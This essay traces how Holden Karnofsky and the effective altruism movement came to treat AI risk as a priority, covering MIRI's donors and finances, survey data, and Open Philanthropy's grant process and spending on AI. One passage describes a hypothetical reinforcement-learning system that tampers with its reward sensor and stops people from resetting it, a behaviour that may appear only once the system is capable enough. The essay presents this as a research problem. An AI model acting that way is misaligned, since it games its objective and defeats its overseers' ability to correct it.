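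Technical progress also weakened Karnofsky's second objection. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes the ones that earn more numerical reward more likely. Because this method produces something that acts, it may be much easier to build an effective agent with it than an effective tool. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units, and the reasons for a result are spread across so many numbers that people cannot read them. Karnofsky's safe tool depended on people being able to inspect its reasoning. He still saw some potential in the idea but now thought it more likely to prove infeasible.

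His wider views had also shifted. In 2007 he believed that people find good ideas mainly by trying things and adjusting to the results. While studying the history of philanthropy for GiveWell Labs, he found more large successes than he had expected, many of them achieved with little such feedback. He was also impressed by how many of Jeremy Bentham's conclusions, reached by fairly simple reasoning, later generations came to accept. This made him more willing to take seriously an argument that was logical but strange and hard to test.

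He kept his position on tiny probabilities. Talking to staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute persuaded him that their case did not rely on them. The staff expected to give positive reasons for thinking a key scenario had a probability of at least 1 percent, or at least 10 percent.

His one remaining doubt in early 2015 was that the cause might no longer be neglected, because it had just attracted so much attention and a gift from Elon Musk. He resolved that doubt over the following year, when he also came to expect transformative AI sooner.

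### Does the inference work?

Karnofsky reasoned that a famous book and a conference had given experts good reason to state any strong objections, and that since they stated none, they probably had none. The strength of his argument depends on how likely experts with good objections were to speak up.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Karnofsky began 80 percent sure that strong objections existed. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no convincing objection in the reaction to the book was 20 percent if strong objections existed and 90 percent if they didn't. Seeing none should then lower his confidence to about 47 percent, and a second test at the conference, with the same odds and result, should lower it to about 16 percent. But if busy researchers with good objections would have kept quiet 70 percent of the time, the two tests together would lower his confidence only to about 71 percent.

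Researchers who disagreed may have been quieter than average, because someone who considers a topic silly has little reason to read a long book about it or attend a conference on it. Karnofsky wrote that successful people are often too busy to think carefully about such questions, which makes their silence weaker evidence of either agreement or disagreement. His second piece of evidence was that the published criticisms did not convince him. This relied on his own ability to judge technical arguments, which he had once thought too poor to use.

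Karnofsky's new inference was better than the one it replaced. In 2012 he had treated the lack of endorsements as a sign that experts had a rebuttal, although they would have been just as silent if they were indifferent. By 2015 he had seen public occasions on which experts could have offered a rebuttal, and people inside the field had told him that the book's points were new to their colleagues. He had also wrongly predicted that AI researchers would dismiss the book. This is decent evidence that no well-known refutation existed, but not that the danger was real, since a claim may go unrefuted because nobody has examined it. To judge whether the danger was real, Karnofsky had to assess the arguments themselves.

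He wrote that his reasons were "far from conclusive" and that a reader who kept his old views would not necessarily be unreasonable. The posts from 2010 and 2012 confirm his original views, but for some of the causes of his change, the only source is his own 2016 account.

### Where the two movements met

Effective altruists came to take AI risk seriously partly through personal contact with rationalists. In mid-2010 LessWrong, the rationalists' blog, carried an article arguing for generous and effective giving, and later that year it ran a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. Karnofsky thought LessWrong had rarely covered the topic before. By 2013 the phrase "effective altruism" was in prominent use, and people from both movements could hear each other's views at that year's Effective Altruism Summit. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in January 2014 that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's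 opinions on existential risk came from the summit.

He said so at the start of a recorded *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), which also shows how much Karnofsky and Yudkowsky still disagreed. Karnofsky preferred the term "global catastrophic risks", a broader category that includes disasters most people would survive. He thought any unprecedented disaster might permanently derail civilisation, so it mattered little whether a danger could kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky replied that if one danger has a 90 percent chance of ending humanity's long-term prospects and another has a 1 percent chance, the first is ninety times worse. They held almost the same view of climate change and bioterrorism, that only a small share of the possible catastrophes would cause permanent ruin. They differed over AI, which Yudkowsky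 considered a break with current trends and Karnofsky was only beginning to investigate.

A few people moved between the institutions and took ideas with them. Daniel Dewey had been a research associate at the Singularity Institute before the Future of Humanity Institute hired him, and in 2015 Karnofsky's organisation paid him to survey the field of AI safety. Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about copper prices in 2010, went from the Future of Humanity Institute to the Open Philanthropy Project and became Karnofsky's housemate. Karnofsky visited Britain in 2014 and 2015 and met more people in the movement there.

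He acknowledged that his changing social circle had influenced him but called it a relatively minor factor, which is hard for anyone to judge about himself. The people he lived and worked with were largely sympathetic to effective altruism, and by 2016 he regarded the movement as his organisation's natural peer group. He also said that he had become more inclined to trust arguments associated with it. That is reasonable if the movement has a good record, but AI risk was his main example of that record, so his trust in the movement and his view of AI risk supported each other.

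### What the surveys show

The wider movement changed too, and its members have reported their views in surveys since 2014. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the surveys, now compares causes from 2015 onward. Global health and poverty clearly led that year.

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that respondents raised their ratings of most causes from 2015 to 2020. After that the ratings spread apart, and climate change and mental health fell to their lowest recorded levels in 2024. Respondents rate each cause separately, so AI's rating could rise without poverty's rating falling by the same amount. Jamie E and Moss (2024) found in *EA Survey* that AI risk and global poverty were the two highest-rated causes by 2022, with biosecurity close behind. Animal welfare joined the top group in 2024. The movement's other causes still have support, since at least half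 of the 2024 respondents thought each one should receive significant resources or more, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025).

In the 2019 survey, reported in Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42 percent of respondents said they had switched cause since joining effective altruism. Of those who switched, 57 percent (about a quarter of all respondents) had moved away from global poverty, and 54 percent had moved towards the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic risks.

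More involved members rated longtermist causes higher than others did, and rated poverty and climate change lower. Rethink Priorities cautioned against making too much of this, because its measures of people's priorities were imperfect and other influences might be missing from the data. The survey also doesn't show whether involvement persuades people that AI matters, or whether people who already care about AI find more to do in the movement and stay closer to it.

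All these figures describe people who chose to answer. There is no list of every effective altruist, so nobody can draw a random sample, and a person who gives to a malaria charity once a year is less likely to see the survey than someone who works for an effective altruist organisation. If committed members answer more often, the results overstate support for work on AI risk among everyone the movement has reached. They are a better guide to the views of people who run its groups and apply for its jobs. Changes over time may also partly reflect differences in who answered.

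### Bait and switch

Some people accuse the movement of recruiting newcomers with malaria nets and then moving them on to AI. The survey results are what one would expect if this were true. Many members first prioritized poverty and later switched to prioritizing the long-term future, and the shift was greatest among the most involved. The drowning child thought experiment is also a much easier introduction than a calculation about trillions of future lives, and MacAskill chose a mild definition of longtermism partly so that more people would agree with it.

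One reply is that AI was not a late addition. People were pressing Karnofsky about it in 2007, before the movement had a name, and by 2014 many effective altruists had donated to MIRI. This answers the claim that leaders swapped one cause for another, but it is a weaker answer to a newcomer who read about bednets and learned about AI only after joining.

Members' own answers are a better test. In the 2023 supplement to the survey, most respondents said that the movement's general ideas had mattered more to them than its particular causes. The supplement also asked whether they would still have become involved if the movement had done little on the causes that interested them most at the time. According to Jamie E and Moss's survey report, 57.2 percent said this was at least probable, while 31.5 percent thought they more likely would not have. The second figure, the share for whom the cause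 was decisive, probably understates the problem, because anyone who felt misled and left was unlikely to answer.

None of this shows that anyone hid the movement's interest in AI, as an accusation of deceit would require. People can also change their minds because they hear a good argument. Karnofsky shifted his own focus from poverty to AI over about eight years, and after publishing a long attack on the cause's main organisation. He did not ask every donor to follow him. In 2016 he still thought that people with little time to investigate could reasonably give to GiveWell's top charities, and he rejected the claim that doing so was irrational for anyone who cared about future generations.

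## Individual donors who paid for the early work

The Open Philanthropy Project did not fund AI safety until 2015. Before then, the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, got most of its money from a few rich people and a larger number of small donors. Its tax filings and donor lists are the best record of who paid for early work on AI risk and how little money it attracted.

### The first backers

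The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after gaining tax-exempt status. It is unclear how much of their own money its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins put in. MIRI's *Top Contributors* does not include them, but it lists only people who gave at least $5,000 and wished to appear. A LessWrong reader went through the tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published the findings as *SIAI* (2011). The early filings show a very small organisation that paid Yudkowsky through research grants and ended 2004 with about $32,000.

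Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the institute's first larger-scale donor. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and that December Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. He joined its board of advisers two months later. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, which together made up most of the year's donations. The Thiel Foundation's donations eventually totaled $1,627,000.

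Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who debated Karnofsky in 2011, began giving around the end of 2010. Fortune (2020) traced his fear of superhuman AI to his early investment in DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought. He also gave to the Future of Humanity Institute and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts.

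Tallinn gave MIRI $1,631,447 directly, within $5,000 of Thiel's total. This understates Tallinn's support, because from 2017 he also funded grants made by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and, later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The two organizations have given MIRI about $4.5 million, though some of that may have come from other donors.

MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its history. Loren Merritt, who develops video software, gave $750,000, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, gave $639,196. More than a hundred others gave between $5,000 and $50,000.

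### Income from 2010 to 2015

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists digitised figures from the institute's tax filings, starting in 2010. The table rounds them to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Year | Total income | Donations | Summit and other programmes | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $915,000 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $956,000 |
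| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,128,000 | $1,238,000 | $7,000 | $948,000 |
| 2015 | $1,659,000 | $1,584,000 | $22,000 | $1,653,000 |

Total income also includes gains and losses on the sale of assets, which is why it is lower than donations in 2014. The gains were $332,000 in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013. The institute sold its annual conference in December 2012, which may explain part of these gains.

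This money supported a handful of people. In February 2011 the institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows received room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month.

### Matching, conferences and blog posts

The institute raised much of its money through matching challenges, in which rich donors promise to match what other people give, up to a limit. The main early ones were:

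- December 2005 to February 2006: Thiel matched donations up to $100,000.
- 2007: Thiel and others offered $400,000. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts his share at half.
- December 2010 to January 2011: Tallinn and Evans matched up to $125,000, as MIRI (2010) announced.

The matching offers didn't always work. Supporters later recalled that the 2007 challenge fell short, though they disagreed about how far. An appeal for $100,000 at the end of 2011 had raised only 20 percent of that when the institute's supporters posted a reminder on LessWrong. A match doubles a small gift only if the rich donor would otherwise have kept the money, and small donors couldn't check that.

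American tax law gave the institute another reason to want many small gifts. A charity that relies on too few donors can lose its status as a public charity and become a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. To avoid this, it normally needs at least a third of its support over five years to come from the public, and each private donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2 percent of total support. If a charity takes in $3 million over five years, the limit is $60,000 per donor. Only $60,000 of a single $500,000 gift would then count as public support, but the full $500,000 would count if it came from five thousand people giving $100 each. The institute was running short of public support during its 2010–11 appeal, so small gifts from LessWrong readers made it easier to accept a large one from Thiel.

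The institute also earned income from its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it first held at Stanford in May 2006 with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. *SIAI* says that admission was free until 2008, but Emerson (2007), the institute's director, was already selling tickets for $50 in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. More than 900 people attended in 2011, according to *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*.

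The Summit and other programmes supplied about 30 percent of the institute's income in 2011. Staff told GiveWell that the Summit was only slightly profitable, so most of that money went on running it. Its main financial value was probably that it let the institute's staff meet possible donors. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute's programme income almost disappeared.

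The audience for these early appeals came largely from transhumanism, a movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, on the life-extension site Fight Aging!, reprinted the 2007 appeal. The popular blog Boing Boing also publicised it, in *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007).

After Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, the institute could appeal for donations directly to people who read him every week. In 2010 he also began publishing a *Harry Potter* fan fiction about rational thinking. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first heard of the institute through the story.

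### Musk's gift

In January 2015, the month of the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. That was more than MIRI's entire income from 2010 to 2015, about $8 million. Like Tallinn, Musk had invested early in DeepMind and given to the Future of Humanity Institute.

Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute did little for MIRI directly. MIRI's income in 2015 was about the same as in 2012 and 2013, and its recorded support from the institute totals $412,252 across all years. Musk's money went mostly into a research competition, which paid university scientists who had no connection with Yudkowsky's circle. Donors who wanted to support work on AI risk had previously chosen among a few small institutes, but now academics could compete for the money as well. Because it was a single gift, it could start projects but could not guarantee anyone a salary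 five years later.

### Cryptocurrency

People who had grown rich from cryptocurrency began to give at about the same time. Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment system, gave MIRI $500,000 worth of Ripple's currency, XRP, in about January 2014. Cryptocurrency prices rose steeply in 2017, and MIRI's donations rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $5.8 million. Part of the increase came from Open Philanthropy, but more than 300 donors gave over $2.5 million to MIRI's fundraiser that December. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $763,970 of that in ether, Ethereum's currency. By April 2026, his total on MIRI's list was $5,411,216. The list includes any matching funds that recent donors' gifts attracted, so he may have given less than that himself.

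The largest of these donors seems to be an unnamed Ethereum investor who gave to MIRI in 2018 and 2021. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, and this investor comes first. If the list runs from largest to smallest, as it seems to, the investor has given MIRI more than Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million.

Tallinn also benefited when the price of ether rose in 2021. He had made a pledge the year before, and his grants increased to between $15 million and $20 million, much of it for AI safety, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

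In 2021 Buterin also gave the Future of Life Institute tokens with a quoted value far above any earlier donation to the cause. Quoted value is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price, which may come from small trades. Selling a very large holding can push the price down before the sale is complete, so the amount a charity can spend depends on how quickly it sells and how many buyers there are.

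MIRI's filings suggest how the gap between a gift's headline value and the cash it produces can vary. American charities record donated assets at their value on the day they receive them and report any later gain or loss when they sell. In 2014, the year McCaleb donated XRP, MIRI lost $129,329 on asset sales. If MIRI sold all the XRP and it accounted for the whole loss, the $500,000 gift produced about $371,000 in cash. In 2021 MIRI lost $495,133 on sales, but that was less than 2 percent of the $25.8 million it received in donations. Ether is much easier to sell in large amounts than XRP was in 2014, so the headline value of an ether gift is a better guide to the cash it produces.

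### Freedom to be odd

Thiel, Tallinn and LessWrong readers paid for the institute to work on problems that no foundation would then have funded. Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised against giving to it in both 2010 and 2012. Without these donors, the institute might well have closed before Open Philanthropy gave it a first grant in 2016.

Individual donors also let the institute change direction. In 2001 it began to design a programming language for AI, but cancelled the project two years later. In 2008 it helped start OpenCog, a project to build general AI. While on its payroll, Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts about reasoning. A funder of AI research could easily have considered these a distraction, but they created the community that later supplied much of the institute's money and staff.

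On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research secret by default, in case publishing it helped people build dangerous AI. Four days later it asked the public for money, and 348 people gave a total of $951,817. They were paying for work they would probably never be able to read, and a government science agency would be unlikely to fund research on those terms.

### Instability and weak review

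The institute's income was erratic because it depended on a few people. *SIAI* calculated in 2011 that the institute's savings would not cover a year of spending. The December fundraisers raised more than $2.5 million in 2017 and $601,120 in 2019, when cryptocurrency prices were lower. MIRI's donations fell by 94 percent between 2021 and 2022, from $25.8 million to $1.6 million. It kept spending between $5 million and $7 million a year, and its net assets shrank from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024. Donations from one good year covered several years of low income, but a research group can't easily plan around cryptocurrency prices.

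Individual donors also provided little outside review. The 2009 theft was discovered because an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, noticed the discrepancies. A commenter under *SIAI* reported that board members had since gained online access to the bank accounts and that the new board consisted of three major recent donors plus Vassar and Yudkowsky. Evans and another large donor, Blake Borgeson, were still on the board in 2024. Donors have good reason to guard against theft, but people who have already given hundreds of thousands of dollars to a research programme are poorly placed to judge whether it makes sense.

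Small donors did ask questions, mostly about costs. In the comments on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the same analysis, readers argued over Yudkowsky's pay and whether the institute should leave the expensive Bay Area. One replied that the institute would probably never have won Thiel's support if it had been based in Atlanta. Yudkowsky answered some questions about how he spent his salary, then refused to take more. Tallinn was an exception among the big donors because he took Karnofsky's objections back to the institute's supporters and argued them through in writing. Even so, the most thorough outside assessment the institute received in its first twelve years was a 2012 essay by Karnofsky, who had decided not to fund it.

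### Thiel's change of side

Thiel appears to have stopped giving to AI safety after 2015, according to Timelines Wiki. MIRI, the institute he had first supported, originally wanted to build a safe superintelligent machine. Its mission until 2007 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Thiel saw such a breakthrough as desirable. MIRI has since moved far from his aims and now wants all AI development to stop.

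Peter Thiel's offer to match $100,000 in donations gave Yudkowsky's institute its first substantial fundraising campaign, but he has since become an open opponent. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, twenty years after the offer, he argued that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to halt science, and he named Yudkowsky as an example.

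## How Open Philanthropy came to fund AI risk, and how much

Thiel and Tallinn could back an idea because it interested them, but Open Philanthropy's staff were choosing grants on behalf of a wealthy couple, and they tried to explain publicly how they chose. They started by picking a cause and decided whom to fund last.

### From a shallow investigation to a grant

Open Philanthropy holds that choosing a cause may be the most important step in giving. Many donors choose one they already care about and become analytical only when they decide how to help it. Open Philanthropy's staff began with a shallow investigation, a brief look at a problem to help them decide whether to study it further.

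*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Coefficient Giving's shallow investigation of AI, described the danger, what a philanthropist could pay for and who else was working on it. The staff found few other funders. Musk had just given $10 million, and MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The staff had been meeting with MIRI since 2011, and in early 2014 they interviewed three senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell.

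They also drew a questionable inference from the open letter on AI that many researchers signed in 2015. They reasoned that if the signatories meant to support work on the risk of losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If the researchers had signed without thinking about it, that was also concerning, because the people best placed to examine the question were not doing so. But thoughtless signatures would show only that the field neglected the question, not that the danger was real.

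Once Open Philanthropy adopted a cause, it put particular staff in charge, and one of them investigated each possible grant. Someone else might then write the public summary. For example, the investigator for the 2017 grant to OpenAI reviewed the grant's page, *OpenAI General Support*, but did not write it, and OpenAI's staff saw the text before publication. Public pages may therefore be less critical than the private discussion.

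Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he and his colleagues had designed the process to give a few key people, himself included, major weight in choosing causes and grants. The approval rules are now simpler, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The organisation recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after its staff first spoke to him. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

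In the last step, renewal, staff check on a grantee's progress and decide whether to continue funding, usually before the results are clear. Open Philanthropy reported that grantees working on policy or field building rarely succeeded or failed clearly during a single grant. Most early AI grants were for field building, which means creating researchers, institutions and careers where few exist.

### Paying for likely failures

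Open Philanthropy's staff did not expect most grants to work, and they were open to work with more than a 90 percent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. Under this approach, called hits-based giving, a funder accepts many failures because a few large successes can make up for them. At a research event in June 2017, Karnofsky compared it to venture capital, where an investor can make ten bets and be content if nine fail (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

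Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing $50 million worth of good. The expected return is $50 million on $10 million spent, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A sensible programme could therefore achieve nothing, and nobody could tell from the results whether the funder had chosen badly or been unlucky.

Two hundred grants at these odds would almost certainly include a success if their chances were independent. But many AI safety grants depend on the same uncertain assumptions, such as that powerful AI will arrive soon and that it will resemble current systems. If those assumptions are wrong, a large share of the grants may fail together. A funder of AI safety may also never learn which grant prevented a disaster, whereas a venture capitalist finds out within some years which companies made money.

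MIRI is an awkward example of hits-based giving. In 2012 Karnofsky had put the chance that its plan would end in disaster above 90 percent. Hits-based giving accepts a 90 percent chance of wasting money, but that doesn't justify taking the same risk of doing harm. However, a grant to MIRI paid for research and did not commit anyone to switching on an AI. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016 and has given it about $15.9 million in all, by MIRI's count, which is a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI.

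### The decision of May 2016

On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority that year. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined what concerned him most. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since people could argue for ever about what counts, he added a more specific definition, which any one of these would meet:

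- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off such a change.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages.
- A technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main cause of such a change.

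This definition covers more than "superintelligence". A system that was brilliant at biology and useless at everything else could qualify.

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure and highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent. In 2010, he had told Beckstead that he could not set even a minimum for the Singularity Institute's chance of success, which was a different question but just as hard to test.

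A survey of leading AI researchers seemed to support him. The median date by which respondents gave machines a 10 percent chance of being able to carry out most human professions was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky put little weight on this. He thought respondents were answering off the cuff, that enthusiasts might be more likely to answer, and that many respondents had probably overlooked how quickly the field was growing.

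He relied more on long conversations about the remaining technical obstacles with three young researchers: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. They were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he admitted that they were not a representative sample. Much of the reasoning was never written down, so outsiders could not check it.

The forecast looks less bold today. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen, who were then leading Open Philanthropy, reported in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was June 2033. This supports Karnofsky's decision to take the possibility seriously, but he needed a separate argument that such AI would be dangerous.

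### The three tests

Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the organisation's usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

In judging the importance of AI, he expected it to do more good than harm, through better medical diagnosis, safer cars and faster science. But he thought a dictator or terrorist might misuse a very powerful system, or a system with a badly specified goal might cause a catastrophic accident. He did not think such an accident was likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He ranked unemployment and inequality lower because they would probably develop gradually, would do less extreme damage and already had more people working on them. Even after discounting the stakes to reflect a 10 percent chance that the technology would arrive in time, he thought they exceeded those of any American policy issue his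 organisation had taken up.

Karnofsky considered AI risk neglected because plenty of money went into AI research and little into studying its dangers. The few organisations that studied them mostly belonged to the effective altruism community and had little contact with mainstream researchers. Musk, the only other large private donor he knew of, had moved his attention to OpenAI. Karnofsky's main doubt was that AI companies, which had begun to show interest, might eventually do all the useful work themselves.

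Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a hundred years away and work on machines that nobody had designed could easily be futile. He changed his mind for two reasons. If the technology arrived within 20 years, it would probably be more like existing AI, so present research was more likely to apply to it. He had also learned of technical problems that researchers could start on right away.

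One of them concerns reinforcement learning, or training by reward. DeepMind had used it to build a program that played Atari games, with the score as its reward. Such a program can do little to raise its score except play well. A much more capable system with access to the wider world might find that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward, set it to the maximum and stop anyone from changing it back. This would correctly solve the problem its designers had set. Tests might not reveal the behaviour, because it would appear only once the system was capable enough. Researchers can look for designs that avoid this before such a system exists.

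Karnofsky also argued that even if the research proved useless, it would train people who could work on the problem later. This makes his argument stronger but harder to disprove, since almost any grant to a capable researcher adds to the number of people in the field.

### The harm that grants might do

Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do damage in this area while trying to do good. His worries were unusually specific:

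- Publicity could produce exaggerated news stories, which might lead governments to regulate too early. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks at all.
- Grants for research that leading scientists considered pointless could make the whole subject look foolish.
- People paid to think about misuse would have a reason to attract attention to it, whether or not attention helped.

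He thought regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or counterproductive, because it could slow useful systems or push research abroad. He was willing to fund independent analysis of the question even if the analysts concluded that governments should do nothing for the foreseeable future.

To reduce these dangers, he wanted technical experts involved in choosing grants. Open Philanthropy had joined the Future of Life Institute's research competition in 2015 only because a panel of experts would pick the winners. In early 2016 its staff also asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't know well, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But several well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who agreed had not thought much about the subject. Karnofsky treated the result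 as only slightly encouraging, which seems right.

He also named the risk of an "echo chamber" in which friends and effective altruists reinforced his opinions. The 25 conversations partly addressed this, but his forecast still came mostly from people inside that circle.

The bet he announced was mainly a commitment of staff time. He knew of few grants that were ready to make, and he said the organisation would formally review its progress in about a year. A year is enough time to learn whether staff can identify people worth funding, but not whether the research matters.

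Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and now ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, wrote in 2020 that he could not tell whether tighter rules in America and Europe would reduce the risk or increase it by favouring countries with weaker standards. But by 2025 Berger and Oehlsen thought that governments had a crucial role and should already be using many of the tools available to them, though they remained sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks.

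### Why AI did not get everything

Greaves and MacAskill later published figures on which AI safety saves 100 lives per $100, even under their lowest guess about the future, while bednets save 0.025. A donor who thought the AI figure had only a 1 percent chance of being right, and counted it as zero otherwise, would still expect to save one life per $100, forty times as many as with bednets. *Worldview Diversification*, an essay from December 2016, explains that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral. It therefore had no objection to gambling as such, and by this arithmetic it should have given its whole budget to AI.

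In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky did not follow the arithmetic that far. Comparing causes often depends on questions nobody can settle, such as whether a chicken matters as much as a person, a tenth as much or hardly at all. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview counts mainly people alive today, another includes animals, and a third gives priority to the long-run future. Worldview diversification means setting money aside for each.

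Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, called these sums "buckets". Their size depended partly on how likely each worldview was to be right, how much would be at stake if it were, and "fairness agreements", which stop one worldview from getting all the money just because its claims are the largest. Under a purely proportional rule, a worldview with a 20 percent chance of being right would get 20 percent of the money, even if its supporters claimed to do a thousand times more good per dollar than anyone else.

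The approach has a drawback, which Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains by comparing it to investing. Someone who knew which share would do best would put everything into it. Diversifying makes sense when the investor doesn't know, or when the best opportunities run out as more money arrives. Both conditions applied to AI safety in 2016, because the evidence was thin and Karnofsky could find few grants to make.

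Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, identified a subtler problem, which is that buckets managed separately can miss changes that would leave every worldview better off. These invented numbers show how:

| Grant | Benefit to people now | Benefit to the long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| Health bucket's first choice | 10 | 0 |
| Health bucket's second choice | 9 | 5 |
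| Future bucket's first choice | 0 | 10 |
| Future bucket's second choice | 5 | 9 |

If each manager picks the first choice, the two grants yield 10 for people now and 10 for the future. If both pick the second, the grants yield 14 for each. Neither manager would switch alone, because each would lose a point by their own measure. Sempere accepted that trades between the worldviews could fix this, but he considered them a hack and suspected that the whole approach had deeper problems. Finding good trades would also require comparing causes more closely, and diversification was meant to reduce the need for that.

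Health and AI grants also face different standards. According to Forbes India, each dollar spent on global health must create as much value as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The head of the Malaria Consortium, a large grantee, told Forbes that the funders wanted a "huge" amount of data. No comparable measure exists for a grant to train AI safety researchers, so the division between buckets rests on judgement, as do most decisions within the AI bucket.

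### What it has spent on AI

Open Philanthropy has published several totals for AI, and journalists and outsiders have produced others. They don't measure the same thing.

| Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about $1 million | a gift to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2015 to 2024 | $336 million | an outside count of AI grants, about 12 percent of all giving |
| Undated | over $370 million | the AI programme's own total, from more than 240 grants |
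| 2024 | $168 million | commitments to technical safety, security and field building |
| 2025 | $351 million | the same categories |
| 2025 | about $400 million | an estimate from two funds' public grant lists |
| To November 2025 | over $580 million | money for building the field of AI safety |
| August 2026 | $352 million | the same categories as the 2024 and 2025 commitments |
| 2026, expected | over $1 billion | the same categories |

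The undated total comes from Open Philanthropy's programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The $580 million comes from an Associated Press report in The Independent, *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. The commitments for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are Coefficient Giving's, and they are the only yearly figures here that readers can safely compare with each other. Commitments doubled in 2025, and in August 2026 alone Coefficient Giving committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

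The $580 million figure is too low to fit with these commitments. Those for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, which would leave only about $60 million for the previous nine years. OpenAI alone received half of that in 2017, and the outside count had already reached $336 million. The Associated Press did not explain how it counted. Its figure may be low partly because grants can take months to appear on public lists, so a total taken from those lists in November 2025 would miss the most recent ones. Adding the 2025 commitments to the outside count gives nearly $700 million by the end of that year, which is a better rough estimate, although it also mixes two ways of counting.

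The 2026 figures also include money that grantees will spend in later years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million to cover three years, or under $23 million a year. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

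AI's share of the whole budget has also risen, from about 12 percent in the outside count through 2024 to about a third in 2025, when Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported total giving of over $1 billion. Global health funding has not shrunk to make room. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the commitment to GiveWell's recommendations at $1 billion for 2026, about the same as the expected sum for AI, and at $4.5 billion in total for 2026 to 2028.

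These commitments help to explain why lifetime totals for the organisation differ. Coefficient Giving claimed over $4 billion in November 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses software to check its facts, confirmed over $5 billion in May 2026 in *Coefficient Giving* (2026). The two figures are consistent if the organisation kept giving more than $1 billion a year. A total above $8 billion may include promised money, since the $5 billion already directed plus the $3.5 billion promised to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028 makes $8.5 billion.

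### Other donors

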